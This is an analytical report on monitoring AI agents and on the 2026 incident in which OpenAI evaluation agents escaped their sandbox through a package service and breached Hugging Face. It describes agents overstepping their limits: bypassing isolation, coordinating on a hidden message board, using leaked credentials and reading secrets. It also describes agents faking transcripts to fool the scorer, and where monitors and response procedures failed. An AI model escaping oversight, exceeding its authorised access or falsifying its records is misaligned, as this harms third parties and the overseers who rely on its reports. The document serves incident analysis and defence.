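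Staff would receive about 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than 1 in 100 would be real. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 42 working weeks. After the first few hundred false alarms, that person would probably pay less attention to the rest.

A monitor that caught every bad trajectory would barely help, since it would produce 100 true alerts among 10,100. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave about 1,090 alerts, with 1 in 12 real. The quickest way to reduce false alarms is to add a second stage, usually a slower or more specialised check that examines only what the first one flagged. Suppose the second stage discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true alerts:

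| Stage | Bad trajectories | Harmless trajectories | Share that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All trajectories | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second stage | 81 | about 500 | 14% |

Reading the remaining 581 alerts takes about 97 hours instead of 1,682, but the developer now misses 19 bad trajectories instead of 10. Nobody will see the extra nine unless they go back to the discarded alerts.

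Anthropic's system in February worked on a similar scale, with its monitor flagging about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third step summarised what was left. Each week a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags. In the version described in April, the second stage removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that also covered the agent's input.

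Anthropic tested that second stage by mixing five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and the system passed on four of them. The test was very small, and Anthropic had not run one for the other monitor's second stage. In real use, an agent twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to concentrate on a few high-risk scenarios, such as sabotage of safety research. A filter this narrow could also discard an intrusion into a stranger's file server, which is worth checking before an operator relies on it for notification.

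The same trade-off applies to review before execution, where a false alarm blocks harmless work. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve commands. Users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that replaces most of these approvals by sorting actions into allowed and blocked. Harmless actions such as reading files skip the classifier. For other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons through anything the first would have blocked.

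| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, in 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 6.6% | 17% |

In 10,000 calls, that means about 40 needless refusals instead of 850. A refusal also causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and calls in a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. But the classifier allowed roughly one in six of the 52 dangerous actions, a sample too small to fix the rate precisely. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

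Unlike OpenAI's monitor, this classifier does not receive the agent's reasoning. Anthropic removes the reasoning so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results so that hostile text from a web page cannot reach it. One of Anthropic's examples of overeager behaviour is an agent using a credential it happened to find, as the agent in the freight case did. The classifier might well have blocked that login, although it checks only for the user's consent.

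### Why judging single actions was not enough

Checks on individual tool calls worked reasonably well while agents ran for minutes and gave up when blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model also did things that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

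In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. These participants seem to have benefited from the results, but a leaked password could have spread just as fast.

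OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like this one. It explained that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. In the freight case, the agent read a public page in call 209 and downloaded a file in call 212, both of which the consultancy's agents do routinely. To see the problem, a reviewer needs to know that the password used in call 212 came from the page in call 209. In a run lasting several days, two such calls might be thousands of steps apart. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a restriction given at the start may have less effect by the end.

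Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It also built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, while the agent is working, for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue. The pause therefore offers little protection against a user who wanted the agent to break in.

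OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The evidence is modest because the model would not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour and OpenAI did the grading itself. In one case rated low-severity, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to reach machines belonging to other employees. That rating may be fair within one company, but if the machines had belonged to another company, its security team would be unlikely to agree.

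OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was adjusting it, aiming to interrupt users less often without weakening protection.

### Training runs and evaluations

Monitoring had gaps even in everyday work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later company report, outdated instructions once led an agent at Anthropic to start other agents outside the company's monitoring. Staff discovered them only after one had deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

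The larger gap in monitoring was in training and testing. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for success. They also run evaluations to find out what a model can do. In both settings the model may use tools, run code and look for ways around obstacles, as it would at work. In April, Anthropic said its after-the-fact monitoring covered only a minority of agents' work in sandboxes and left out reinforcement learning and most evaluations. A separate system checked training runs, but Anthropic warned that it might not reliably catch rare incidents. OpenAI's coverage figure of 99.9% came from a monitor for standard internal coding work, so it does not measure how closely the company watched training and tests.

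Agents can escape the sandbox that might reasonably have led a developer to consider these settings safer. The model that posted to GitHub was being evaluated at the time, as were the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

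Anthropic kept logs of all its reinforcement learning and most of its evaluations, so investigators could search them after an incident, provided nobody had tampered with them. But investigators needed a reason to search, and if no monitor covered an evaluation, they might have to learn of the incident from the company whose server the agent had entered.

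## Warnings and responses around the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that a system of AI agents had entered its production servers. OpenAI discovered four days later that the agents were its own. People or tools at OpenAI had detected agents misbehaving on three occasions before the intrusion, according to the technical report the company published on 26 August.

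Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. Nearly every warning involved Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software through Artifactory. Agents that should have been working alone also used it to leave notes for each other.

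### Three warnings in six weeks

Agents began leaving each other messages during training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file asked others to upload it, and by the next day other agents were finding such messages and adding their own. By 26 May, agents had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did with this information, which the leaders who handled the incident in July did not have.

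On 13 May, an agent looked for a file on Hugging Face using a user's access token (a kind of password for software) that was publicly visible online. On 26 May, other agents used such tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these incidents to the July intrusion. But the tokens' owners were affected parties six to eight weeks before Hugging Face's servers were breached, and OpenAI gives no date on which anyone told them.

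On Saturday 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was systematically probing other machines. The responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

OpenAI does not give their reasons. Probing presumably looked unremarkable in a test of a model's hacking ability. But the agents' task was to attack the test's own targets, and Artifactory was part of the infrastructure around the test. Agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but responders discovered this only in July.

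Staff who have to decide whether to stop a run don't need to believe that an escape is likely. If a pause costs C, an escape costs L and the probability of an escape is p, a pause is worthwhile when

p > C / L

If a pause costs $20,000 and an escape costs $5 million, both invented figures, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of an escape is above 0.4%. By 27 June the responders knew that agents were moving through the network by an unintended route, so the real probability was surely higher.

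The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity overloaded Artifactory and brought it down. An alert followed on Sunday 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

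By ordinary security standards, this was a quick response. Preserving the storage was also wise, because the rebuild cleared the message board. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed, although one team had seen it in May and on-call responders had identified it eight days before. As far as the leaders knew, they were dealing with a compromised software service. They had no reason to think that agents from separate runs were working together and had been reaching the internet for weeks.

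OpenAI's list of events includes three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Another attempt succeeded at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

OpenAI's account contains no further alert until 19 July. On 9 July, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and began storing files in a stranger's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

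Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. When it published this account on 16 July, it had already gone to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents or who was running them. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, confirms that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew of OpenAI's involvement. Hugging Face had therefore reported and disclosed the incident before the operator notified the company.

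On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's announcement had described thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, apparently built on a tool for security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had taken a service offline because agents in a security evaluation had taken control of it. Someone who knew both facts might have searched OpenAI's network records for connections to Hugging Face, but OpenAI does not mention such a search.

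OpenAI's response finally began with an alert about its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure again, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It is unclear when the company would have noticed anything if the agents had left its systems alone after 13 July.

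On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident only when it heard that the credentials no longer worked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts the exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

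By luck, the two companies had the stolen credentials as a shared identifier, which was missing in the freight case. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

Tom's Hardware put the delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days. By the dates in OpenAI's report, it was about nine, counting from the first exposure of data on Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July:

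| Stage | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting | 8 days and 7 hours, until the alert on 19 July |
| Attributing | 12 to 36 hours, until some point on 20 July |
| Deciding and finding the contact | Less than a day; the companies were already in touch |

The public announcement was less clear about who had detected what. OpenAI (2026) described how its models got into Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but a reader would naturally take it to cover Hugging Face as well. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) says people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed its agents' hacking until after the FBI was notified. The dates in the technical report support this account.

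On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It was still notifying the owners of those services.

### Coverage, judgement and communication

Detection took up nearly all of the nine days, so better monitoring seems the obvious remedy for that delay, but it would help much less with what happened in the six weeks before.

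| Period | What went wrong | Would better monitoring have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Response leaders did not learn what an internal team had seen | Little, since people had already noticed |
| 27 June | On-call staff misjudged an alert | Perhaps, if the alert had included the agents' reasoning |
| 5 to 7 July | Response leaders restarted evaluations without the earlier findings | Little before the restart |
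| 8 to 13 July | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning | Yes, if someone had acted on the alert |

OpenAI monitored its coding agents and many of its training runs, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover these evaluations, which left a gap from 8 July onwards. This was unfortunate because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", and other agents refused to take part for similar reasons. When OpenAI later replayed the incident with newer monitors, it found that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

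An alert only helps if the person who receives it stops the run. In a hypothetical case where a monitor catches 95% of escapes and staff stop the run after half of the alerts, 47.5% of escapes end in a stop. A perfect monitor would raise this to only 50%, while stopping the run after 90% of alerts would raise it to 85.5% with the original monitor. In June, the failure was in the decision made after the security tool had worked.

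A monitor that read the agents' reasoning might have led to a better decision in June by showing whether they were attacking their assigned targets or looking for a way out. Still, the responders had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network. They seem to have lacked a rule for how to respond more than they lacked information. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS recommends setting such rules in advance, with thresholds for scanning, credential use and attempts to bypass controls, and a prescribed action for each.

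Passing on knowledge is a different problem, and more alerts could make it worse by burying the important ones. On 5 July, the response leaders needed to know what colleagues had found on 27 June and in late May. A shared case file for each system would have been an easy way to tell them, because the June findings would have come up as soon as somebody opened a new incident on Artifactory. IANS also advises companies to compare agents' behaviour across runs, which would have been useful here because a note left by one agent looks harmless until another agent acts on it.

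The response leaders might still have fixed the weakness and restarted the tests even if they had known. But the message board and the internet access in May were evidence of a wider problem than one faulty service, which would have been a good reason to keep the evaluations paused or at least to watch them closely.

The evidence about May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently reviewed the agents' conduct, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The decisions of late May, 27 June and 5 July fall outside that period. More may come out through the courts or regulators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states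 have asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Reduced safeguards and hindsight

OpenAI says it deliberately ran the evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do, since refusals would hide how well they can hack. It switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and did not use its new safeguards for long-running agents, including the monitor that can pause a session.

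This is a good reason to switch off refusals, but not to leave out a monitor that alerts staff, because such a monitor doesn't change what the agent does or how it scores. A monitor built to flag hacking would go off constantly during a hacking test, so it would have to look for attacks on anything other than the test's targets, which is harder but possible. For example, it could have flagged a message board between agents that should not have been able to communicate, since that was not part of the test.

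OpenAI's other explanation is that the warning signs are clearer in hindsight. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post published the same day it writes that they "should have". The blog post's wording is closer to the truth. Nobody at OpenAI in May could have been expected to foresee an attack on Hugging Face, but the internal team could see that agents were on the internet without permission. The people who responded on 5 July had proof that someone had taken over a service from inside the research environment.

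Jake Williams, a security specialist who advises IANS's clients, focuses on that date. He argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and failed to add monitoring that would detect the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Whether or not it was legally negligent, his criticism of the restart is hard to rebut, because it relies only on what OpenAI knew at the time and because agents were back on the internet within about a day.

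Other specialists think the main mistake came earlier. Several told TechCrunch in July that human error in isolating the test was to blame, according to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026). Researcher Martin Boone said that an isolated environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Dan Guido, who founded the security company Trail of Bits, pointed to the combination of failed isolation and disabled protections. Stricter isolation would have been better than a fast alert. But many research tasks need software packages or web pages, and the agents got past restrictions that OpenAI had tested, so an operator would be unwise to rely on isolation alone.

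OpenAI's account of the incident also drew criticism. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the July announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. Jessica Hebenstreit, also of IANS, welcomed the publication of the August report but thought it made OpenAI look worse. She objected that the report urges other companies to learn from the incident without telling them what to do. That objection is a little harsh, because OpenAI describes many of its own changes, several of which other operators could copy.

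### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In August it said it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, with four parts:

- triggers for escalation, graded by severity, which include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing a third party's security controls
- a procedure for handling concerns, whether they come from a monitor or an employee
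- a clearer list of the security, safety and other teams that must take part in a response
- named authority over decisions such as pausing an activity, isolating a system, notifying affected parties and approving a restart

The triggers cover the message board, so the findings of 27 June would now require escalation. The procedure also applies to what employees notice, so under it the May sighting would probably have reached someone with authority. Its effectiveness depends largely on whether staff follow it, and OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it published the report.

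The most concrete change is a time limit on severe alerts, which now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes this pause as automatic, but a person still has to make it. In August, OpenAI was still developing a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

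Even so, under the new rule the on-call staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. Round-the-clock paging may matter as much, since all three security alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. The Hugging Face intrusion also happened at a weekend, and the company has also changed its paging so that someone is alerted within minutes on any day.

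The rule would still have been hard to meet on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03. Allowing half an hour for the page and another half-hour for the decision, staff would have had to pause the activity by 13:03, before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. But staff didn't link the alert to ExploitGym until later, so they didn't yet know which activity to pause. To meet the limit, they would have needed a run number attached to each request, or permission to stop many runs at once.

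OpenAI is building a tool that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. The response in July was slower. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still active.

To close the gap in coverage, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

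The new rules are much vaguer about notifying outsiders. OpenAI lists coordinating notifications to affected parties among the decisions that need an owner, but only "where appropriate", and it does not say when that is. Staff have 30 minutes to decide whether to pause a run, but the rules state no time limit for telling a company that an agent has entered its server.

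## Reconstructing agents' actions from records, July to October 2026

Hugging Face had to work out what happened on its servers before anyone told it whose agents had been there. It gave a first account on 16 July and published a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI meanwhile searched its own records for the same events, and three outside researchers examined part of them.

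### What Hugging Face recovered

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which describes two sets of records. One set was Hugging Face's own logs from the machines that process datasets, an affected group of containers, and the API through which other programs use the site.

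The other set came from a sandbox that a customer of Modal ran for testing code. The agents had taken it over and used it as their base throughout. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while it was stopping the intrusion. It worked out which shell commands and test submissions the entries represented, matched them to its own logs, and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging fewer than three actions each.

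Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would have seen what happened on its own machines but little of the preparation. Most affected parties, including the freight company, will not get to see such logs.

Hugging Face used language models for much of the log analysis. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The model deciphered most of the commands that the agents had split up and encrypted, and helped separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, and it advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before they need one.

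Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the 17,600 actions failed. According to the same article, whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they set an option called DryRun, which makes the service simulate the command without carrying it out. This shows why a log should include the arguments of each call, since a log of only the command names would have looked like a series of attempts to destroy things.

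Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the intrusion, and it relied on OpenAI's account to describe how the agents had left their original sandbox. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", although about 700 agents took part. To the target of an intrusion, hundreds of agents that share a base and pass credentials to each other can look much like one.

The agents' motive was even harder to establish. Hugging Face reasonably inferred that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their test, because the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to such challenges. OpenAI gives much the same explanation. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' reasoning for the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and concluded that many agents were already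 confident that their tasks were impossible. These agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and hoped to learn this from records of other test runs. The difference matters to Hugging Face because investigators would check different files for stolen answers than for evidence about a scorer.

### Stored data and searchable records

OpenAI had far more data, but searching it was expensive. By early August, its models had scanned more than 7 billion logs, using 3 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and the article suggests about $7 million as a reasonable estimate. Each log took about 1.5 seconds of GPU time on average and, at $7 million in total, cost about a tenth of a cent.

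However well OpenAI had organised its logs, investigators would still have needed something to read the agents' reasoning, because they were also looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined in advance. But a question such as "Which runs contacted Hugging Face, and with whose credentials?" should need only a database query. For that, each tool call needs a record with separate fields for the run, credential and target, like the one sketched earlier for the freight case.

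The material that OpenAI gave the outside reviewers shows how much effort missing fields can cause:

| Field | What the reviewers had | What they did about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of each call | Approximate start and end of each transcript | Estimated the times and checked the method against 20 exact ones |
| Agent and run | Names that agents had chosen for themselves on the message board | Traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them |
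| Parent agent | Assignments scattered among tens of thousands of messages | Followed the assignments from agent to agent |

OpenAI retrieved exact times for those 20 calls, so at least some of the missing data existed. It told the reviewers that there was not enough time or computing power to reconstruct the times for every action. Without those times, the stored data does not give an auditor a usable audit log.

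Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the company's package service, so the credential in a request didn't identify the run that sent it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, mainly to close a security hole, but separate credentials also make attribution much easier. Hugging Face had a similar weakness. The agents' movement through its systems involved one shared credential with full administrator rights, according to noze.

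Logs can also stop arriving without anyone noticing. In an unrelated incident in February 2026, OpenAI lost audit log events for some of its API services because a setting was missing after a move to new software. A second fault had disrupted monitoring of the logs, and no alarm was set to detect a drop in log volume, so OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer. Its engineers fixed the fault within two and a half hours of opening an incident, which suggests that an alarm on the number of events per hour would have prevented much of the loss.

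When records have gaps like these, finding no evidence of an event is a weaker sign that it didn't happen. In July, for example, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package service with one they controlled. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the false image. That is strong evidence that none did if the service logged every download, but much weaker if it missed some. OpenAI did not state in its report how complete the logs were.

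### What the outside reviewers could examine

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the full report, gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The full report gives a formal window of 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review covered only seven questions about the agents, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of the company's own investigation, so despite the wider window it did not examine how staff had handled the June alert.

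On the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds activity investigators already know about. After the reviewers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI widened the search to any agent that had touched the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The reviewers also received about 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could request more data and question OpenAI's researchers, but they could not search its infrastructure themselves. They also could not run the model behind most of the intrusion, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

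To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because container resets had erased recent transcript entries. The check was possible only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

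Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This used about $400,000 of free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the intrusion. It made errors that the reviewers didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lying by GPT-5.6 Sol but were not confident that they would have detected it.

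OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgements during drafting. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have. The criticism is partly fair, but the review corrected the accepted explanation of the agents' motive, which few companies' own reports would have done.

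According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that, as well as establishing when events happened, investigators should ask whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions, which training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. To answer these questions, they would presumably need training records and permission to run the model. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months and to follow a narrower one that establishes the basic facts.

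### Transcripts that agents had altered

The two reports published on 26 August differ on whether the agents successfully falsified their own records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one of them, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run in its place.

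Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different copy of the logs, but the reviewers believed that a grader would have used transcripts like theirs. The reviewers' finding is more convincing because it includes a count and an example. All the falsified calls they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer. Few of the agents showed any interest in deceiving people. The reviewers could not rule out subtler changes.

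An investigator who suspects that a transcript is false needs a record that the agent could not reach. If an agent had hidden a command sent to Hugging Face, its transcript might have looked harmless, but Hugging Face's servers would still have received the request. The message board is less reliable because agents had gained administrator rights over the service that stored it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so they could have deleted or edited messages. The reviewers thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail, and because the agents had little reason to do it.

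### Addresses, account names and timing

An affected party usually starts with an internet address, an account name and a time. None of these reliably identifies an operator.

In this case, a company that blamed whoever controlled the sending address would have accused the wrong organisation, because the addresses led to other victims. Many of the agents' requests came through the sandbox of Modal's customer, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. Others came through a public website that takes screenshots of pages. Later the agents connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, so some of their later traffic presumably looked internal.

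Account names were just as misleading. The agents found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, so any actions taken with these would have appeared in the logs under those users' names. Names that agents choose for themselves can also confuse people. The reviewers first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, was a project stage, and they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The use of a message board doesn't point to a particular operator either, since agents from other companies have set up similar ones.

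Timing is more useful for ruling operators out than for identifying them, because an agent that was not running cannot have sent a request. But it can also support a match. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show OpenAI's agents losing access at that time. The start times match less closely. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 on 9 July, while the first confirmed code execution in the sandbox on OpenAI's list is at 08:30. Failed attempts before the first success may account for the six-hour gap, but neither company explains it.

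Suppose that 200 operators could have run the agents, that the address fits half of them and that the timing fits one in ten. If the two clues are independent, the number of candidates left is

200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10

These numbers are invented, but the result is typical of what investigators can learn from addresses and times. Such evidence may justify politely questioning ten companies, but not publicly accusing one of them.

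A matching stolen credential is much stronger evidence because two long random strings do not match by chance. But the credentials that connected the two investigations on 20 July did not prove who had carried out the intrusion. The agents had left some stolen data in public places, and the password for their outside storage account had leaked online, so a stranger could have had access to the same files. Settling the question required OpenAI's records of its own agents.

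### Matching records from both sides

The companies discovered the match when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. More systematically, each company could compute keyed hashes of the credentials, addresses and file names in its investigation, using a shared secret key, and compare the results. Neither would have to reveal anything that did not match. An identifier attached to every outgoing request would be better still, but it might not have survived in this case because the agents sent many requests through other people's services.

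Where no identifier exists, investigators have to match by time, and the accuracy of the clocks becomes important. If a relay forwards R requests per second and the two clocks may differ by up to d seconds, the number of requests that could correspond to one line in the receiving log is about

R × 2d

At 20 requests per second, clocks that differ by up to 5 seconds leave 200 candidate requests, while a difference of up to 0.05 seconds leaves two, which an investigator can probably tell apart by size or destination. Synchronising clocks over a network is routine, so an operator has little excuse for the larger error. Both companies gave their times in UTC, so no one had to convert time zones.

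Investigators can reconstruct agents' actions only as far back as the surviving records go. According to OpenAI, its agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, 91 days before the company connected them with the intrusion. OpenAI could look back that far partly because responders had preserved the service's storage on 5 July. With the 90-day retention typical of audit logs, a record from 20 April would have expired on 19 July, the day of the alert.

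The affected party's records are at greater risk because it may not know it has a reason to keep them. In the freight case, the consultancy's message arrives 24 days after the login, which leaves 66 days before the entry is deleted from a 90-day log. If the consultancy gives the time in UTC, the account and the sending address, and asks the freight company to suspend deletion, an engineer can save the relevant lines the same afternoon.

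## Telling affected organisations: cases, delays and criteria

An affected party can save its logs only if somebody tells it in time. Three cases from 2026 have reliable dates for both the agent's act and the notice. The affected party was notified about 9 days after the act in one case, 81 days after in another and 83 days after in the third.

In the table below, a public announcement doesn't count as telling the affected party, because that party may have heard earlier or may not have recognised itself in it.

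| Case | Agent's act | Operator learned | Affected party told | Public told | Who discovered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic | Anthropic, in a review of old tests |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Unknown | 18 September, by the *Wall Street Journal* | Unclear; a testing company told Google |
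| OpenAI: German wiki | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers | A moderator of the wiki |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, by the Australian government | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
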